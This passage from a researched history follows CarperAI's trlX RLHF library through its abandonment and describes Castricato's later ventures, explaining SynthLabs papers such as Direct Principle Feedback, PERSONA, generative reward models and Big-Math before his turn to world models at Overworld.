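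DPO also had a model that people wanted to use. Lambert, the interviewer, credited DPO's rise to Zephyr, a chatbot that Hugging Face trained with it. ILQL never had such a model, and CarperAI trained its own chatbot, StableVicuna, with PPO. Timing may also have helped DPO, since by the autumn of 2023 hobbyists had much stronger open models to train than a year earlier. The trlX paper did not compare ILQL with DPO, so it doesn't show which gave better results.

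### Companies or hobbyists?

Castricato also told Interconnects that CarperAI was badly placed to benefit from ChatGPT. He had designed trlX from the start for companies with perhaps a thousand GPUs and an engineering team, but the people who turned up were bloggers. They wanted help with a model of 400 million parameters while he was training one of 40 billion.

Some evidence supports him. His own request for support for GPT-NeoX, EleutherAI's software for training very large models, is among the first 15 entries in the issue tracker. Weights & Biases' tutorial *Implementing RLHF* described trlX as built "from the ground up to focus on RLHF at scale". But "from the very beginning" is too strong. By his own account, trlX began as a small fork for the team's own use. The developers also did a good deal for small users, providing notebooks that ran in a browser, adding LoRA and memory-saving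 optimisers in version 0.4, and changing the adapter software in version 0.7.0 to give "greater access to RLHF training in low-resource settings". The paper lists people with one GPU first among the intended users.

It seems that trlX was meant to serve both groups but that its main algorithm, PPO, suited only one. A hobbyist could install the library easily enough, but getting PPO to work took many trial runs, and there was little reason to bother once DPO was available.

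### The last changes

Ecosyste.ms lists six releases of trlX, all within about nine months of the repository's creation. The notes for version 0.7.0 don't give an exact date, but an older copy of CarperAI's *Transformer Reinforcement Learning X* includes a request to cite a software record from June 2023. Two of the developers' benchmark reports on Weights & Biases, from 21 and 22 June, are consistent with that date. The newest report there is from 16 August, so somebody was still testing trlX that summer.

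Ecosyste.ms lists the last push, meaning the last upload of changes to any branch of the repository, on the evening of 8 January 2024. Its contents are not known, but it may have been housekeeping. The current README includes a request to cite the conference paper, with its page numbers, so someone must have edited the file after the paper was published in December. That edit could well have been part of the last push.

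After that, the developers stopped responding. In one later twelve-month period, according to Ecosyste.ms, users opened seven issues and one pull request (a proposed change to the code). None of the issues had received a comment, compared with an average of three per issue over the project's lifetime, and nobody had merged any pull requests. Some interest remained, as 244 people starred the repository in the same period. In July 2026, *CarperAI/trlx*, Good First Issue's list of tasks for beginners, still gave 8 January 2024 as the date of the last push. One task it recommended was a memory improvement requested in February 2023. The notes for version 0.7.0 list that improvement as done, but nobody had closed the request.

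There is no known announcement that trlX had gone into maintenance or been abandoned. In March 2025 the repository had 98 open issues, and its owners had not archived it, which would have made it read-only and warned visitors that work had ended. The README had no such warning in June 2026 either. EleutherAI's *Training LLMs* still listed trlX in March 2026 among the libraries "we currently recommend people use out-of-the-box". That looks like an oversight, as the project had not changed in more than two years.

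Releases of trlX stopped in June 2023, before DPO caught on that autumn, so DPO's popularity cannot explain why they stopped, though it may explain why nobody resumed them. Castricato's departure that summer fits the timing better, but he had written little of the code himself. Only 7 of the 337 commits (recorded changes) appear under his full name. Jonathan Tow, who made 51 commits and published the last release, was among the people best able to maintain trlX. He was still at Stability AI in 2024, but was working on language models that used other tools.

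### What took its place

TRL, the neglected library that Castricato and Havrilla had forked, outlived trlX. By the end of 2023 Hugging Face had revived it and added support for DeepSpeed, the feature whose absence had prompted the fork. This gave TRL much of what trlX offered for medium-sized models. NewReleases' *pypi trl 0.7.2* shows TRL moving from version 0.7.2 to 0.13.0 in about fifteen months, during which trlX had no releases.

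Newer libraries addressed the problem of copying weights for larger models. OpenRLHF, which Lambert mentioned as a newcomer in February 2024, generates its rollouts with vLLM, a fast text-generation program, and sends it the new weights after each update. verl, which began at ByteDance, can train and generate on the same GPUs and rearranges the weights when it switches between the two. Both libraries appeared after trlX's last release, so neither caused its development to stop, but they gave later users a better starting point than trlX.

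Reviving trlX has also become harder. Its trainers for large models date from the first half of 2023 and rely on the first generation of NeMo, which NVIDIA deprecated from version 25.04 onwards. Using them now would mean rewriting them or running outdated software. NVIDIA has also replaced its own RLHF library, NeMo-Aligner, with NeMo RL. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) still cites the trlX paper, along with OpenRLHF.

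## SynthLabs and the research that continued there

Castricato's next company, SynthLabs, came out of EleutherAI, as CarperAI had. It worked on preference learning for about a year and then turned to mathematical reasoning. Castricato has since moved from language models to simulated worlds.

### From an EleutherAI project to a company

SynthLabs grew out of a project that Castricato and Nathan Lile worked on at EleutherAI with its executive director, Stella Biderman. Castricato and Lile founded the company with Francis deSouza, former chief executive of the gene-sequencing firm Illumina, and Biderman became an adviser. As chief of staff at Stability AI, Lile had often travelled with Mostaque, according to Mathews and Garfinkle.

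SynthLabs announced itself in the last week of February 2024. Metz (2024), in *Microsoft, ex-Google CEO back startup that aims to make AI systems work*, reported that its seed investors were M12, Microsoft's venture fund, and First Spark Ventures, the firm of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. The company declined to say how much they invested.

Castricato told Interconnects that week that he had been building the product for six to eight months, which would put the start in the summer of 2023, about when he left Stability. He called it a "fully auditable" alignment platform. A customer would say what it wanted from a model, and the platform would train the model, test it, show where it failed and repeat the cycle.

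One of his examples was a chatbot that sells airline tickets. General benchmarks would miss most of what an airline worries about, so the platform would create tests for that business. Companies that used trlX had needed their own engineers, but SynthLabs offered to do much of the work for them.

By December 2024 Lile, now chief executive, was describing SynthLabs as "first and foremost a research lab". In *Founders Feature*, an interview published by M12, he told McNulty (2024) that he wanted it to become the leading open-science lab for post-training, the stage of development that includes RLHF.

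### How Direct Principle Feedback works

SynthLabs published its first paper in the month the company launched. *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, 2024) addressed the problem that language models often discuss topics they have been told to avoid. A chatbot for applicants to British universities, for example, might be told not to discuss American ones. Naming the forbidden topic in the instruction can make a model more likely to bring it up, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. The researchers wanted a single model that would avoid any topic its operator named, without new training for each one.

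Their method, Direct Principle Feedback (DPF), simplifies Anthropic's constitutional AI. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, then trains on the revisions. The trained model generates new answers, a person or an AI system ranks them, and the model learns from the rankings. DPF skips the ranking and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO) to each original answer and its revision, treating the revision as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

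The interest in critiques began before CarperAI. Castricato told Interconnects that for *Cut the CARP* (2021), he and others had collected about a million stories with editors' criticisms and used them to train a model that judged stories.

To build the DPF dataset, the researchers had GPT-4 suggest 200 everyday subjects and removed the unsuitable ones. GPT-4 then proposed about 2,500 pairs of close alternatives, such as Nike and Adidas, which the researchers checked by hand. One member of each pair became the forbidden topic and the other the topic to discuss instead.

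The researchers generated the conversations with Stable Beluga 2, which Stability and CarperAI had released in July 2023. The first conversations were stilted, so the researchers had the model outline each one before writing it. Every conversation had to drift naturally from the permitted topic to the forbidden one, which the chatbot would mention in its last reply.

Stable Beluga 2 then criticised that last reply and rewrote it without the forbidden topic. The researchers hid the plan at this stage because the model often failed to remove the topic when the plan was included. They discarded any conversation in which the chatbot had mentioned the topic too early, the original reply didn't mention it, or the revision still did.

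The result was 162,000 conversations. Generating them took about 2,000 hours on A100 GPUs, after 20,000 to 30,000 hours of prototyping.

### One pair, step by step

One pair of topics in the paper is live orchestral performance, which is forbidden, and synthesised music concerts. The planned conversation moves from musical tastes to live concerts, then the user's favourite concert, then "crossover concerts", and ends with the chatbot recommending a live orchestra.

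Suppose the user finally asks what to see next (the wording here is invented). The original reply is "You'd love hearing a symphony orchestra live", and the revision is "You'd love an evening of synthesiser music". The training example then has three parts:

- **Prompt:** the instruction to avoid live orchestras and discuss synthesised concerts, followed by the conversation up to the last reply.
- **Rejected answer:** the orchestra reply.
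- **Preferred answer:** the synthesiser reply.

The way the two replies were made determines which is better, so nobody has to rank them. They also share a context and differ mainly in the behaviour that the researchers want to change. Two answers sampled independently might also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and DPO would train the model on all of those differences.

The researchers set DPO's β to 0.5, which is high, because they wanted to add one skill without otherwise changing the model. With this β, a margin of 2 in favour of the synthesiser reply gives an implied preference of σ(0.5 × 2), or about 0.73, compared with 0.55 when β is 0.1, so the model can reach the same loss with a much smaller change.

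### Did it work?

Castricato and colleagues trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OpenHermes, a chatbot built on Llama 2, and compared them with the same models before this training, Meta's own Llama 2 chatbot and GPT-4. The test conversations used pairs of topics that didn't appear in training. The table gives the share of replies that mentioned the forbidden topic, with a margin of error of about one percentage point.

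| Model | No instruction | Told to avoid the topic |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 7B | 33% | 36% |
| OpenHermes 7B with DPF | 34% | 17% |
| OpenHermes 13B | 34% | 34% |
| OpenHermes 13B with DPF | 34% | 15% |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 33% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 33% | 13% |

Before DPF, the instruction didn't work on OpenHermes. Afterwards, it cut mentions of the forbidden topic by half or more, nearly to GPT-4's level. The trained models still discussed the topic as often as before when it wasn't forbidden, so they had learnt to follow the instruction, not just to avoid certain subjects. Their scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

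GPT-4 marked the replies, including its own. Two of the researchers marked 200 replies without knowing which model had written them, and agreed with GPT-4 98.5 and 94.5 per cent of the time, so its marking is probably sound. A more serious problem is that the test conversations came from the same synthetic process as the training data. The results show that the skill carries over to new topics, but real users may raise a forbidden topic in ways that don't appear in the conversations Stable Beluga 2 wrote.

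The experiment also did not compare DPF with a ranking-based method, so it shows that DPF works, but not whether skipping the ranking hurts performance. The researchers left testing bans on two topics at once or on a whole category to future work, and they acknowledged that the method could make censorship easier.

They also tried ILQL, trlX's alternative to PPO, but could not find settings that worked. The model either mentioned the forbidden topic or wrote incoherently. This is further evidence that ILQL lost to DPO partly because it was harder to use, not only because of bad timing.

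### PERSONA and conflicting preferences

Ordinary RLHF combines everyone's judgements into one reward, which tends to favour majority opinion. *PERSONA* (Castricato, Lile and colleagues, July 2024) offered a way to test whether a model can adapt to different people. One co-author, Rafael Rafailov of Stanford, was the first-named author of the DPO paper and also worked at SynthLabs.

The researchers built 1,586 fictional Americans from individual census survey records. They added personality traits, values and quirks, and used GPT-4 to fill in details and remove contradictory profiles. They also took 3,868 questions, many of them controversial, from PRISM, an earlier survey of how people around the world judge chatbots.

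The dataset's preferences were created using DPF. GPT-4 answered a question without information about the user, then rewrote the answer to suit a persona. The dataset records the rewrite as that persona's choice. When GPT-4 later played the persona and chose between the two answers, it picked the rewrite 96 per cent of the time. The dataset has 200 pairs for each persona, or 317,200 in total.

Without the persona's profile, models gave a suitably personal answer only about 5 per cent of the time. Giving them the profile and having them summarise the relevant parts before answering worked best.

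To check the role-playing, the researchers recruited 80 people to imitate 20 of the personas and compared their choices with those of language models. They used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here *p_o* is the observed agreement and *p_e* the agreement expected by chance. If two people choosing between two answers would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.7 means they agreed 85 per cent of the time. Castricato and colleagues report kappas mostly between 0.6 and 0.8 for GPT-4's agreement with people, though elsewhere in the paper they describe its accuracy as relatively low.

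Even the higher figure shows only that people and GPT-4 imitate a persona in similar ways, not that a real person with that age, job and temperament would want the same answer. GPT-4 also wrote, revised and judged the answers, so a model could do well on PERSONA by matching GPT-4's idea of what such people are like. The personas cover only the United States.

### A reward model that gives reasons

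An ordinary reward model scores each answer without explaining the score. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, replaced it with a language model that reads two answers, writes out its reasoning and names the better one. An off-the-shelf chatbot can do this too, but its verdicts may not match people's, so the researchers trained their model on a dataset of preferences.

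In the most successful version, the judge wrote several lines of reasoning about each pair. Some led to the recorded preference and some did not. DPO then trained the judge to favour the reasoning that had reached the right verdict. The judge's probability *p* that an answer *y* beats a reference answer also converts back into a reward:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A judge that is 80 per cent sure therefore gives a reward difference of log 4, or about 1.39, which PPO can use.

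All the judges started from Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning judge was right on 73.9 per cent of held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the general-purpose dataset used for training. That was about the same as ordinary reward models and better than the untrained judge's 67.8 per cent. On RewardBench, a separate benchmark, the reasoning judge scored 81.9 per cent, compared with 77.8 for the untrained judge and 78.9 for a trained judge that gave no reasons.

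The gap was wider after training on problems in maths, code and logic. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, the reasoning judge scored 87.2 per cent, while an ordinary reward model did worse than chance. The ordinary models were still better on questions like those in their training data, scoring about 94 per cent compared with the reasoning judge's 90.2 per cent.

Training the judge only on successful reasoning barely improved its results on UltraFeedback, so it seems to have needed the unsuccessful reasoning as well. The scores also rely on a majority vote over 32 judgements per pair, which takes a lot of computation. Mahan and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their judge, so it is unclear whether a chatbot could learn to exploit its mistakes.

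### From preferences to reasoning

The next two papers moved away from human preferences. In January 2025, Xiang, Snell and colleagues argued in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* that models struggle with hard maths partly because textbooks print finished proofs and leave out the false starts. They proposed training models on records of the search, including dead ends, and then using reinforcement learning.

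Reinforcement learning of this kind needs many problems with answers that a program can check. A month later, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) published *Big-Math*, a set of 251,122 such problems filtered from more than 640,000. The target in January's paper had been more than a million. They removed proofs, which are hard to check automatically, and rewrote about 47,000 multiple-choice questions to require a full answer, because a model can earn a reward on multiple-choice questions by guessing.

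When answers can be checked, annotators don't have to judge which of two solutions is better. CarperAI had built its tools around those judgements, but its other specialism, reinforcement learning, was central again.

### How open was SynthLabs?

SynthLabs told Metz at its launch that some of its software would be open source. Its research has been fairly open, though it has shared data more openly than trained models.

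| Work | What SynthLabs and its partners released |
|---|---|
| Direct Principle Feedback | Training code in an EleutherAI repository; the authors also say they share the models |
| PERSONA | Dataset; benchmark code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence |
| Generative Reward Models | Method and results, with no link to code or weights in the main text |
| Big-Math | Dataset and filtering code |
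| Alignment platform | No known public release |

The PERSONA data are on SynthLabs' Hugging Face account. PyPI, the main Python package index, lists a package called "genrm" among Lile's projects, so some code for the reward models may be public too. None of these releases replaced trlX as a general RLHF library. For DPF, the team used a copy of Hugging Face's Alignment Handbook.

SynthLabs also gave something back to EleutherAI. Castricato said it had lent the collective a machine with H100 GPUs for the DPF paper.

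In February 2024 Castricato and Nathan Lambert were planning another open project, OpenCAI, a public dataset for constitutional AI, with computing power from the cloud company Lambda Labs. They wanted users to be able to swap principles in and out, so that one model could suit people with different values. There is no sign of a release under that name. PERSONA pursued a similar aim five months later and used the same revision technique, but Lambert was not an author.

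Few of CarperAI's developers followed Castricato to SynthLabs. Of the seven people credited with trlX in June 2023, only Castricato and Duy Phung appear on these five papers. Phung had joined SynthLabs by October 2024. Dakota Mahan, a lead author of the reward-model paper, had worked on Stable Beluga with Castricato, but it is unclear whether Mahan belonged to CarperAI.

It is also unclear what SynthLabs is doing in 2026. Big-Math, from February 2025, is its latest known research.

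### Castricato's turn to world models

Castricato founded his next company, Overworld, in 2025. It builds world models, AI systems that simulate an environment a user can move around in. He had been studying language models for nearly eight years and felt he was reaching a dead end, according to Fortune's *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026). "We basically have passed the point of doing real fundamental LLM research," he said. "Now it's just applications." He gave up his doctorate at Brown to start the company.

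He was a founder arguing for his new field, and not everything he had co-authored supports his argument. The January 2025 reasoning paper, which lists him as an author, set out many open research questions about language models.

His co-founder is Shahbuland Matiana, the one trlX contributor whose next job had been hard to trace. Matiana was the first author of *Cut the CARP*, so the two had worked together since before CarperAI existed. In GamesBeat's *Overworld releases AI-based Waypoint 1.5 real-time world simulation system*, Matiana gave a different account of the company's origin. He said he had wanted to recreate the freedom of lucid dreams since he was a teenager, and that OpenAI's video generator Sora convinced the pair in 2024 that the technology was ready. The two accounts are compatible, but Matiana's dates the idea to a time when Castricato was still publishing with SynthLabs.

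Overworld, first called Wayfarer Labs, raised $4.5 million in a round led by Kindred Ventures, according to Pulse 2.0's *Overworld*. Its Waypoint models predict the next video frame from the previous frames and the player's key presses and mouse movements, without a conventional game engine. The company designed them to run on a home computer at up to 60 frames per second.

Overworld has continued to make open releases. Its *Waypoint-1.5-1B*, a model with 1.2 billion parameters, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use, unlike StableVicuna's licence.
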